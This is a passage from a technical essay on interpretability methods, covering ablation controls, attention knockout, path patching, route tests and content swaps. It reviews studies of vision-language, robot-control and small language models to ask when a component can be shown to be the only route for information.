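In InternVL, editing the claimed bottleneck damaged vision in general and lowered text reading by 76.8 points. Editing the later control layers lowered text reading by almost as much, 73.2 points, but left the other scores close to normal. The edit was therefore more selective at the layers that Steinberg and Gal rule out. They interpret this contrast as support for their claimed location, arguing that edits disrupt other tasks only at the layers that really route text.

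At layer 2, removing the first direction reduced text reading by 68.0 points. Removing five directions, including the first, reduced it by only 54.6 points but nearly eliminated spatial reasoning. If the edit removed only text information, removing more directions should not leave the model better at reading text.

The Qwen3-VL-4B result is better evidence that the edit removed text information, because the reading score fell by 56 points while the other tasks changed little. However, editing different layers can hurt those other tasks. Extending the edit by one layer, to layers 17–20, lowered the counting score by 18.5 points, and editing layer 18 alone lowered the score on general questions from 75% to 62%.

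Even an edit that removed only text information at these layers would not show that they are the only route. Information in the residual stream passes through the layers in series, so removing it completely at any point before the model uses it should stop the model from reading. The edit may do the most harm at a particular layer because the chosen directions capture the text best there. The most sensitive layer in Qwen3-VL-4B also depended on the test images. It was layer 18 for everyday photographs, 30 for a general text-reading benchmark and 4 for infographics. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit at the most sensitive layer reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 42.3%, so some text information remained after the edit or bypassed the directions it removed.

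Steinberg and Gal also painted out random boxes that contained no text and removed the resulting directions. Text reading fell by only 0.1 points, so the main result is not an artefact of painting over images. They matched the boxes to the text regions in number, size and shape, but not in how much the edit changed the activations. A swap would test the claim more directly. If the selected directions carry the text, moving the values along them from a photograph of a sign that reads "OPEN" to one that reads "EXIT" should make the model read "OPEN" without affecting its counting.

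### What each control can exclude

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random components, matched in number and layer | That any similar edit would do as much harm | Whether the component matters for many tasks |
| A task in the same format that doesn't need the information | That the edit stops the model from answering at all | Whether the main task is simply easier to disrupt |
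| Double dissociation: a second component whose ablation harms only the other task | That one task is more fragile than the other | Whether the information has another route |
| Restoring the original activation | That something other than the replaced activation caused the harm | Whether the harm was lost information or general damage |

These controls help only if the code ablates the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. In GPT-2 small, the resulting scores barely correlated with those from a correct ablation (0.057), and the two sets of five most important heads did not overlap.

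With the code corrected, Huang selected the five heads whose ablation most harmed the copying of a repeated word sequence, and tested them on new examples. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected five.

These heads clearly matter more than most, but they may not be specific to copying. Huang subtracted the harm that the same ablations did to arithmetic, which left a difference of 0.139. About 8% of random sets gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274), so general damage remains a possible explanation. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right even before ablation, so Huang had to measure the harm with log-probabilities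 instead of accuracy. A control task that the model can do would be more convincing.

A single random component is a poor control because components vary so much in how much harm their removal does. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested a cube-manipulating agent built on the language model Gemma 4 31B, with 30 attempts per condition. Zeroing one selected head reduced the agent's successes from 19 (63.3%) to 3 (10.0%), while zeroing one other head in the same layer reduced them to 14 (46.7%). Zeroing the selected head did more harm, but one comparison cannot show how unusual that head is within its layer.

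Swaps need matched donors as well as matched components. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each donor with one that follows the same rule but uses different random tokens. Any recovery that remains must come from content that does not depend on the specific tokens. The study attributes an effect to its proposed circuit only if the matched donor produces more recovery than both this control and a swap of an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit.

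Mazaheri's experiments included asking the model to name a passage's language and, in the same format, to say whether the passage contained a question mark, which did not require knowing the language. Replacing layer 39's residual stream with its average for the same task reduced accuracy at naming the language from 98% to 38% but raised accuracy on the question-mark task by 8 points. This is good evidence that the edit removed something the model needed to name the language and left it able to answer in general. Replacing the residual stream with zeros instead reduced accuracy on every task, by 44 points for naming the language and 50 for the question marks. The same component can therefore look selective or generally important depending on the replacement value.

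The control question had only two possible answers, so it might have been easier for a damaged model to answer correctly. A double dissociation addresses this by finding a second component with the opposite pattern. In Mazaheri's data, zeroing the MLP at layer 39 reduced accuracy on the question-mark control task by 22 points and had no effect on the language tasks, so the control task was sensitive to at least some damage. But this is not a clean double dissociation, because the residual-stream result used averages and the MLP result used zeros. Neither method produced both results, since replacing the MLP's activations with averages had almost no effect on any task and zeroing the residual stream harmed performance on all of them.

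Restoring the original activation is the weakest of these controls. It shows at which positions the model needs the component, as in Quirke's clock-time problems, and it checks that the harm came from the replaced values. But restoring the activation both brings back the missing information and removes whatever was disrupting the later layers, so a full recovery fits lost information and general damage equally well.

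## Blocking one route and leaving the others open

Ablations and swaps change what a component carries, so they affect everything that reads from it. To test a single connection, a researcher can leave the component unchanged and block one later component from reading it. This is a form of occlusion, which means hiding an input region or blocking a connection so that later computation cannot read it.

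### From masked images to blocked attention

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to test whether an image classifier recognised the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They covered different parts of the photograph with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output each time. When the square covered the region that their visualisation linked to one of the network's feature maps, activity in that map fell sharply.

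Covering an image region with a grey square blocks every route that information from the region could take through the network. This can show that the classifier needs the region, but not how the information travels. In a transformer, researchers can block some routes and leave others open, because information moves between positions only through attention.

The usual method is attention knockout. An attention head at position i gives each position j that it can see a score s_ij, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

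w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The head multiplies what it reads at each position by that position's weight, then adds the results. To block the connection from j to i, the researcher sets the score s_ij to minus infinity before the softmax turns scores into weights. Since exp(−∞) is zero, position j gets no weight, and the other weights grow in proportion to add up to 1 again. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Setting the score to zero would leave position j with some weight, because exp(0) is 1.

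A knockout leaves a good deal readable:

- The reader keeps whatever its own residual stream already holds, including anything it read from position j in earlier layers.
- It can still read position j through any head or layer that the block does not cover.
- Every other position can still read position j, and the reader can still read those positions.

The block also hides everything else at position j, not just the source information, and makes the head put more weight on other positions than it normally would. It therefore needs matched controls, as an ablation does.

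### Giving each path its own input

Path patching sends corrupted information along chosen paths and keeps the other paths clean. Wang and colleagues used it to measure how one attention head, the sender, affects a later receiver. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the sender's activation with its activation from a different sentence. They held all other heads at their original values and recorded the receiver's resulting activation. Then they ran the model on the original sentence again, replacing only the receiver's activation with the recorded one. Holding the other heads fixed stopped the change from travelling through them, but the MLPs could still respond, so the measured effect included paths through MLPs.

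Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a skip connection around each. They rewrite it so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples it. The output is then 6x₃ + 3x₂ + 2x₁ + x₀, which is 12 when every copy is 1. Setting only x₃ to 0 lowers it to 6, so the path through both layers accounts for half of the output. Ablating f₀ lowers the output to 4, because f₀ also feeds the output directly.

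To test whether M is the only route, a researcher feeds the corrupted input to every path that avoids M and checks whether the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summarise such tests as

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the supposedly unimportant paths corrupted / average change with all paths corrupted)

Researchers tried this on two induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard account, these heads use the current token directly and find the right earlier token with the help of a single head in the first layer. This account explained only 28.2% of the two heads' effect on the model's loss. Allowing the induction heads to also read the relevant tokens through the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%. Much of the effect therefore came through routes other than the standard one.

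A path that looks unimportant on average can still matter a great deal on a few inputs. When rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead of the average. This suits bottleneck claims, since a single reliable exception refutes them.

### Opening and closing both sides

A complete route test has four conditions. In each one, the researcher changes the source and measures how much the output responds.

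| Named route | All other routes | If the named route is the only one | If either route is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Full effect | Full effect | Full effect |
| Open | Closed | Full effect | Full effect | No effect |
| Closed | Open | No effect | Full effect | No effect |
| Closed | Closed | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Papers often report results only for the intact model and the model with the named route closed. Like noising alone, this comparison cannot distinguish a sole route from one of two routes that the model needs together. To tell these cases apart, the researcher must close every route except the named one. This is harder because it requires a list of all the other routes, and cutting so many connections may break the model for unrelated reasons.

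The condition with every route closed checks the other three. If the source still affects the output, the list of routes is incomplete. If the model does better with every route closed than with only one closed, the single closure did some general damage. Patching cannot provide this check when the researcher closes routes by inserting corrupted values, because closing every route reproduces the corrupted run. With attention blocks, closing every route gives a separate measurement.

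Two studies contain enough results to fill in the table. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) examined Laya, a model that answers a question about a text by scoring a list of options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token that the model uses to compute the option's score. They blocked attention from each marker to its option's name, and separately deleted the descriptions from the input.

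*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The tokens that produce the robot's actions (action tokens) can get information from the instruction by attending to the text directly or by attending to image tokens that have already attended to the text. Shi and colleagues blocked attention between text and images, attention from action tokens to text, or both, and measured success on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

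| Test | Named route | Other route | Both open | Named closed | Other closed | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, one fine-tuned version | Option names | Descriptions | 86.4% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 12.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | Instruction through image tokens | Instruction read directly | 96.0% | 11.5% | 96.5% | 10.5% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | Instruction through image tokens | Instruction read directly | 93.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 71.5% |

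Laya shows two routes that can replace each other. Blocking either one alone barely lowers accuracy, but blocking both lowers it to 12.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on this mix of questions. The model may have kept choosing the same few wrong options, or blocking both routes may have damaged it.

The LIBERO-Goal results are what we would expect if the information had only one route. In these tasks, the scene stays the same and the instruction sets the goal. Direct access to the text made no difference, but blocking attention between text and images reduced success to about the rate a robot would achieve by attempting the same one of the ten tasks every time. The instruction apparently reaches the actions only through the image tokens.

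The same two blocks give a very different result on LIBERO-10. With both routes closed, no instruction could reach the actions, yet the robot still completed 71.5% of the tasks, so it can work out most of them from the images. Missing instructions therefore cannot explain why success fell to 39.0% and 0.0% when only one route was closed. Much of that drop must be general damage, and detecting it required testing with both routes closed.

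### Two channels in conflict

Names and descriptions normally point to the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which of Laya's two routes produced it. To separate the routes, Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description. On 320 questions, the fine-tuned version chose the option with the right name 66.9% of the time. Blocking the name connections in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, and blocking the description connections there raised it to 86.2%. On questions with the original names, blocking the name connections lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 90.0%.

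Another version of Laya, trained on examples with randomised names, followed the name only 11.2% of the time. With the description connections blocked in layers 14 to 17, it followed the name 55.9% of the time. So the name route was still there after training, but the descriptions normally outweighed it.

### Measuring the share that takes one route

Many routes carry only part of an effect. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured these partial effects in language models that choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Their score, the agreement gap, is the log-probability of the verb that fits the original phrase minus that of the other verb. In Pythia-1B, it averages +3.48 on the original phrase and −3.48 on its partner with the opposite number. They define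 a component's effect as the fraction of the distance between these two scores that the gap moves when they replace the component's activation with its activation on the partner phrase.

To find how much of a neuron's effect travels through a later head, Yao and colleagues repeat the swap while holding the head's reading from the neuron's position at its original value:

routed effect (neuron → head) = effect of neuron − effect of neuron with head blocked

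For a neuron that comes after the head, they swap the head and then restore the neuron:

routed effect (head → neuron) = effect of head − effect of head with neuron restored

"Blocked" here does not mean a score of minus infinity. The head keeps working normally and only misses the change in the neuron.

Suppose swapping a neuron lowers the gap from 3.48 to 2.09, an effect of 0.20. With the head blocked, the swap lowers the gap only to 3.13, an effect of 0.05. The routed effect is the difference, 0.15, or three quarters of the neuron's effect.

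This arithmetic cleanly divides the total effect between the routes only if their separate effects sum to it. In every case in the table, a neuron feeds two heads, A and B, and has a total effect of 0.20.

| How A and B combine | Effect with B blocked | Effect with A blocked | Routed through A | Routed through B | A's share of the routed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% |
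| Each strengthens the other | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 64% |
| They partly overlap | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83% |
| Either is enough | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

When the heads strengthen each other, the routed effects add up to 0.28, more than the neuron's whole effect, because the formula counts their interaction twice. When the heads overlap, the routed effects add up to only 0.12. If either head alone is enough to produce the whole effect, both routed effects are zero, even though the two heads together carry all of it.

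Yao and colleagues use shares like those in the last column to colour a diagram of two competing heads, after setting negative routed effects to zero. They include a neuron from before the heads if blocking both heads removes at least 5% of its effect. A neuron could therefore send 94% of its effect elsewhere and still appear to act entirely through one head. The shares show, as intended, which of the two heads carries more of a neuron's effect, but they give little evidence about whether either head is the only route. Swapping the leading head gives better evidence. The swap moved the gap from +3.48 to −1.25, which is 68% of the way to −3.48, so about a third of the effect must have bypassed that head.

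### What a successful block establishes

In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) blocked individual attention heads in Qwen3-14B from reading parts of the text while the model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. One head helped the model choose a code over a similar one it had mentioned earlier. This head placed 33% of its attention on the earlier mentions, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking its access to them removed all of its effect on the choice, while blocking matched positions elsewhere removed none. Blocking another head from reading the relevant part of the code list removed 70% of that head's effect.

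This is good evidence about where the first head gets its information, but "all" refers only to that head's effect, not to all the model's information about the similar code. Other heads may read the same mentions. It is also unclear what the first head takes from these mentions. Editing the earlier mention out of the text weakened the model's choice, but Saha Roy found no difference between replacing it with filler and with another code.

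Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested a simpler network, with two layers of one attention head each. It had to close nested brackets in the right order, so at each closing bracket it needed the most recent bracket still open. The head in the second layer placed at least 98% of its attention on that bracket. Blocking this one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random connection.

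Blocking a random connection is a weak control because that connection would normally receive almost no attention. Blocking the main connection forces the head to spread its attention over positions it usually ignores, which could itself do damage. But patching supports the stronger interpretation, since restoring the clean activation just before the second attention layer recovered nothing, while restoring it just after recovered everything.

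Classifiers could also recover nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the network's activations. Removing the directions for depth, or a few directions for distance, had almost no effect on accuracy. But Sharma and colleagues found that these directions help determine which positions the head attends to, so the ablation results did not show that they were irrelevant.

A network this small has few routes that could bypass a blocked connection. Sharma and colleagues trained the same design four times to match verbs to subjects. Blocking the connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of the four runs. The other run presumably used a different route, even though the design and task were the same.

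### Copies that the block does not reach

The main weakness of attention knockout is that other tokens may already have copied the information it is meant to block. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that blocking attention between two positions at one layer does not remove information that passed between them at earlier layers. Blocking it at every layer prevents this direct transfer, but a third position can still read the source and pass the information on.

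In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They blocked the answer position from reading the question directly at all 36 layers. When the question came after the image, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. They explain that information from the question had already reached the tokens between the question and the answer, and could pass through them to the answer position.

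When the question came before the image, the same block changed nothing, while hiding the image lowered accuracy by 0.096. They conclude that the model does not use a question in that position when it answers. The block alone cannot establish this, because the image tokens come after the question and can carry information from it to the answer. Their analysis also found that the question changes what those tokens encode.

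Laya is a more extreme case. Blocking its markers from reading the text at all 28 layers did not change its accuracy (90.3%), even though the questions are about the text. The information must have reached the markers another way. Other tokens could have relayed it, or the markers could have read it in two further layers that the block did not cover. Skipping those two layers also had little effect (89.4%), but Khan and colleagues did not combine the skip with the block. In contrast, when the markers were blocked from reading names directly at all 28 layers, the fine-tuned version followed the name in only 3.8% of conflicts, so relays carry little of the information about names.

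Information can be relayed through many positions that each contribute little. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how models combine the tokens of a long word at its last position. Each middle token passes on information about the first token during a window of two or three layers. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered the study's score by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words, although each position contributed less in the longer words.

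Copies can also be weaker than the original. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 16 heads that carry a pointer from a word naming a shape to the end of the prompt. When these heads read values from another input at the shape word only, the model gave the answer those values predicted in 47.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% when they did so at the question mark only. Some of the pointer was therefore available at the question mark, where blocking the shape word would not affect it.

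To exclude relays, a researcher can block every position except the named reader from reading the source. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) did something close to this in prompts where the model had to copy a name. The position producing the answer could still read the name directly, but the surrounding context tokens could not. In two prompt templates this made copying fail, partly because the later positions attended less to the name. The context tokens seem to help the model find the name, even though it can read the name directly. This resembles the case in the route table where the model needs two routes together.

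### All layers or a few at a time

Researchers can block a connection at every layer or only in a narrow window of layers. Comparing the results indicates where in the network the model reads information through that connection.

| Connection | Measure | No block | All layers blocked | Most harmful single layer or window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, markers to names | Follows the name in conflicts | 66.9% | 3.8% | 15.0% (layers 16–19) |
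| π0.5, actions to images | Success on LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| π0.5, actions to text | Success on LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 39.0% | Close to 93.5% |
| OpenVLA, actions to text | Success on LIBERO-10 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% at several layers |

In Laya, hiding the names from the markers in a window of four layers has most of the effect of a complete block, so the information moves from the names to the markers mainly in those layers. Patching results support this. Restoring the original names' activations repaired 93% of the damage at layer 12, 56% at layer 16 and almost none at layer 24, while restoring the markers' activations repaired 4% at layer 12 and 90% at layer 16. By the later layers the markers already contain a copy of the information, so hiding the names from them there has little effect.

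The number of layers blocked at once affects the result. Blocking one layer at a time lowered Laya's name-following by at most 41.2 percentage points, compared with 51.9 for the most effective window of four layers. No single attention head accounted for more than 8.8 points, so a study that tested only single heads could have missed the route.

Severe damage from a complete block but only mild damage from blocking any single window suggests a distributed route, in which the model reads the information at several depths and can do without any one of them. The text connection in π0.5 has this pattern. General damage can produce the same pattern if small disruptions build up over many layers. The LIBERO-10 results with both routes closed suggest this explanation, as does a narrower block in the same study. Hiding only the words of the instruction lowered π0.5's score by an average of 1.3 points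 over four sets of tasks, compared with about 14 for hiding all the text, so most of the harm seems to come from losing other text tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text.

Shi and colleagues also describe information in OpenVLA, another robot model, as broadly distributed, because blocks at many layers reduce its success to zero. This case is different, because if a block at any one of several layers stops the robot, the layers cannot replace one another and the model needs the connection at each of them.

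Opening the connection in one window of layers while keeping it closed at all others can separate these cases. If each of several windows restores performance on its own, the model can read the same information at more than one depth. If none does, the model may need to read at several depths, or closing the other layers may be causing general damage. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* restored the context tokens' access to the name in one group of layers at a time, and found that one or two layers were enough for those tokens to get the information the model needed.

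## Swapping the content of a channel

Blocking a connection can show that a model needs something it reads there, but not what the model does with it. A component might receive a name and use it to look up another fact, or it might receive a finished answer and pass it on. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a swap that distinguishes these cases and tested it mainly on small networks where they could list every route.

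Their question comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared channel broadcasts it to many specialised processes that use it. Building such a channel into a network does not guarantee that the trained network will use it to broadcast information. Bottleneck claims have the same problem, because a component can be the only route for a fact even if the researcher doesn't know what the component carries.

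### Two memories and one channel

Each input describes a world of four objects, four people and four places. Some records show who holds an object, and others show where a person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires one record of each kind.

The main model, AFGW, has 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads only the records about holders, another reads only the records about places, and the other two read no records. The modules run for four rounds per answer token. In each round, every module writes a message, the messages compete, and a weighted mixture of them reaches all four modules in the next round. For the football question, the module that reads the place records gives the answer, so it is the receiver, and the module that reads the holder records is the sender. The roles reverse when the question asks which object is at a place.

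The output layer takes as input the question, the answer so far, the receiver's final state and what the receiver last read from its own memory. Information about who holds the football can therefore reach the answer only through the channel, which makes the channel a bottleneck for that fact by design. He and Wu trained the models on final answers alone, so the design does not determine what the sender puts in its message.

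### Three possible answers

In the recipient input, Jeff is holding the football in the room, and Bill's location is the hospital. The donor input differs in both respects: Bill is now the one holding the football, and his location is the kitchen. The researcher runs the model on the recipient input but replaces the sender's message with the one from the donor run. A receiver that ignores the message will output "room". A receiver that forwards an answer the sender computed will output "kitchen". A receiver that takes Bill's name from the message and looks up his location in its own memory will output "hospital".

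An ordinary patch uses a donor that differs from the recipient only in who holds the football, so Bill is in the hospital in both inputs:

| Donor | Receiver ignores the message | Receiver forwards the sender's answer | Receiver combines the message with its own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: only the football's holder differs | Room | Hospital | Hospital |
| Three-answer: Bill's place differs too | Room | Kitchen | Hospital |

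The ordinary donor forms a minimal pair with the recipient, so it is still the right choice for testing whether the holder's name travels only through the channel. However, it cannot show whether the channel also carries the place. If the receiver combines, the channel is a bottleneck for who holds the football but not for where Bill is. If the receiver forwards, both facts reach the answer through the channel.

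He and Wu trained two models to show the difference. In each model, the sender could read both kinds of record. They randomised the receiver's records while training one model, so that only the sender could work out the answer. They trained the other with intact records, and tested both models with intact records.

| Result on 512 new inputs | Receiver's records randomised in training | Receiver's records intact in training |
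|---|---|---|
| Correct, channel on | 512 | 510 |
| Correct, channel off | 90 | 119 |
| Gives the donor's answer after an ordinary patch | 512 | 512 |
| Gives the donor's answer after a three-answer swap | 512 | 0 |
| Gives the combined answer after a three-answer swap | 0 | 512 |

Accuracy, ablation and the ordinary patch give nearly the same result for two models that do opposite things. Randomising the records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make four further models forward the answer, in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. He and Wu also built four reference networks whose design fixed where the computation happened, and the three-answer swap identified that location in all 4,096 cases.

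### What the main models do with the message

The four main models had separate memories and intact training records. He and Wu tested each on 512 inputs for which the three possible answers differ.

| Answer given | No swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's answer (message ignored) | 2,006 | 15 |
| Donor's answer (forwarded) | 17 | 20 |
| Combined answer | 9 | 1,990 |
| Anything else | 16 | 23 |

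The swap raised the share of combined answers from 0.4% to 97.2% and hardly changed the number of forwarded answers. Replacing a message with itself changed no outputs, and neither did swapping the last round's message, which no module reads. Some of the remaining misses were ordinary mistakes. When He and Wu gave the models a world that actually combined the donor's holders with the recipient's places, the answers matched those from the swapped run in 2,021 of 2,048 cases.

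In another variant, one sender supplied three receivers, which held information about people's places, colours and access rights. Swapping a single message made all three give answers that combined the new message with their own information in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without a swap, so the channel also acts as a hub for all three receivers.

### From the message to the answer

The message can affect the receiver by changing the queries with which the receiver searches its memory, or by entering the receiver's state directly. To separate these effects, He and Wu kept the donor's message in place but restored the receiver's last-round queries to their values from the run without a swap. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original message and inserted only the queries that the swap had produced, which reproduced the swapped output in 2,047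 cases.

These results are very close to what we would expect if the channel were the only route for the information. Both tests matter, because a model that needed both the message and the queries, like an AND gate, would pass the first test and fail the second.

The queries also identify a particular person. He and Wu used a second donor in which a third person, Cara, has the football. Inserting that donor's queries made the models give Cara's place in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without intervention. Adding random changes to the queries, as large as the change made by restoring them, preserved 93–97% of the swap's effect.

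This is unusually good evidence that a component is a functional bottleneck, because the architecture has a direct route past the queries and the trained models barely use it. The evidence covers only the values that these swaps produced. He and Wu also compared complete answers, so they would have missed a bypass that changed the probabilities without changing the answer.

The bottleneck also depends on the output layer, which in the main models has direct access to what the receiver last read. He and Wu trained four matched models without this link and swapped the sender's messages in all three rounds that matter. On one set of inputs, restoring the last round's queries undid 487 of 547 changed answers, while restoring the last three rounds' queries undid 546. Without the link, some of the information therefore reached the answer through queries in earlier rounds.

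### Loss beyond the missing information

He and Wu turned the channel off by replacing the message to every module with zeros in every round. Accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that need both memories, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one.

They also worked out how much of this loss is unavoidable without the missing information. With the channel off, the receiver's state after the first round depends only on the question, the answer so far and its own records. This remains true after every later round, because the receiver gets only zeros from the other modules, and for every later token, because the earlier tokens depended on nothing else. Two inputs with the same question and the same records in the receiver must therefore produce the same answer, even if different people hold the football. The best any predictor can do is give the most probable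 answer for each group of inputs that share a question and receiver records.

He and Wu calculated that this predictor would score, on average, 53% on one of their datasets and 46% on the other, well above a blind guess among four places. The models scored only 21% to 27%.

| Model | Correct with channel on (of 512) | Correct with channel off | Best predictor without the channel | Loss that missing information requires | Further loss |
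|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, first | 490 | 137 | 271 | 219 | 134 |
| Dataset A, second | 505 | 124 | 271 | 234 | 147 |
| Dataset B, first | 503 | 119 | 238 | 265 | 119 |
| Dataset B, second | 508 | 108 | 238 | 270 | 130 |

The missing information therefore does not account for 31% to 39% of each model's loss. He and Wu conclude that the models learned to depend on the channel more than their design requires. General damage could also contribute, but the small loss on one-memory questions shows that the receiver can still search its records and produce an answer. The zeros themselves are not the cause, since zeros, average messages and messages from other inputs all left scores far below the best predictor's in four earlier models trained on less data. The models probably never learned to guess well without a message because they always received one when they trained on two-memory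 questions.

The size of an ablation loss is thus a poor measure of how much information a component carries, even when the component is the only route. The calculation also fails when there is another route, because the receiver can then have more information than its own records contain.

### When a second route can replace the channel

He and Wu next added a direct link between the two modules that read records. During training, they set the channel to zero on a random half of the examples, so the models had to learn to use the link. They trained one model on each of the two datasets and tested each model on 512 inputs.

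| Condition | Model A, correct answers | Model B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 364 | 363 |
| Channel set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Channel resampled from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Second route set to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Second route resampled from another input | 240 | 304 |
| Both routes set to zero | 120 | 147 |

Zeroing the channel eliminated only 22 and 6 answers, so a researcher who used zero ablation alone would conclude that the channel barely matters. Resampling it eliminated 96 and 84. The three-answer swap moved 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, while random noise of the same size moved only 3 and 2.

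A zero message gives the receiver nothing to act on, so the receiver relies on the second route, as it learned to do in training. A resampled message can name the wrong person and contradict the second route. The loss from resampling shows that the models use what the channel carries, but not that they need it, since they can answer nearly all the same questions when the message is set to zero. Setting both routes to zero causes a large loss, as expected if either route alone is enough.

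Restoring the receiver's queries also undid the effect of swapping the second route's content, in 265 of 266 changed cases for one model and all 154 for the other. Both routes lead into the same queries, so the restoration test can show where the routes meet but not which one carried the information.

A possible bypass may also go unused. When the second link started at zero and the channel stayed on throughout training, the models never learned to use the link. In four other models, the receiver could have answered alone because it could read both kinds of record, but turning the channel off lowered their combined score from 2,002 to 458 of 2,048. The opposite happened in two models where a single module read all the records and the output layer could also read the channel. They answered every question correctly, and inserting a donor's message into what the modules received changed none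 of 2,048 outputs. Listing the possible routes can rule out a bypass that the wiring doesn't allow, but only interventions can show which of the remaining routes a trained model uses.

### A known carrier in a pretrained model

The routes in a pretrained transformer are harder to list, but the swap needs only a known carrier and a predictable answer. He and Wu tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The model first answered a question about who owns something by writing a name, and the token for that name was the carrier. A later message showed a table of names and locker codes and asked for the code belonging to that name.

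When He and Wu replaced the residual stream at this token in layer 4 with its value from a donor, the number of combined answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128. The number of times the model gave the donor's own answer rose only from 5 to 11, so the model mostly looked up the new name in the current table. The swap changed 72 outputs. For 70 of them, restoring the answer position's original attention weights in layers 20 to 27 undid the change, and inserting the changed weights into an ordinary run reproduced it. When they used random weights that differed by the same amount, both tests succeeded for only 2 of the 72.

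The test therefore shows that the content of the name token can redirect a lookup in a pretrained model, but the model also has other ways to find the owner. When He and Wu replaced what later positions read from that token with average values at every layer, the model still answered 69 questions correctly, down from 100, presumably because it could read the original ownership facts again.

### Ablating a workspace in large language models

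Gurnee and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, claim to have found something like a global workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describe the experiments with colleagues in an invited response, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Gurnee's team used the Jacobian lens, which measures how changes to an internal activation affect the model's later output tokens, averaged over many contexts. This gives each token its own direction in the residual stream. The representations built from these directions, which the team calls the J-space, account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

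In one experiment, the team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". As with the three-answer swap, the second result is more informative because forwarding the inserted content would have produced "French", so the model must have combined that content with the question.

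After the swap, the model still continued the passage in Spanish, so information about the passage's language must affect the continuation by a route outside the swapped representation. At most, the J-space could be a bottleneck for answering explicit questions about the language.

Gurnee's team also removed all the strongest J-space representations at once. Dehaene and colleagues report that the model kept most basic abilities but did worse on tasks that needed flexible reasoning. This is evidence that those tasks need the representations, although the tasks might also be easier to disrupt than the basic ones. It does not show that the J-space is the only route, because in the experiments Dehaene and colleagues describe, nobody changed the passage's language while holding the J-space fixed.

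Two studies of other models suggest that much of the information can take other routes. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran similar tests on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. At each position in layers 24 to 48, they removed the ten lens directions that best reconstructed the activation. Of the answers that had been correct, 64% remained correct, compared with 97% when they removed ten directions belonging to random tokens. The selected directions therefore matter, but other routes may have supplied the information for the answers that remained correct. The edit may also have left part of the information in place, since the lens directions explain only about 4% of the variance in this model.

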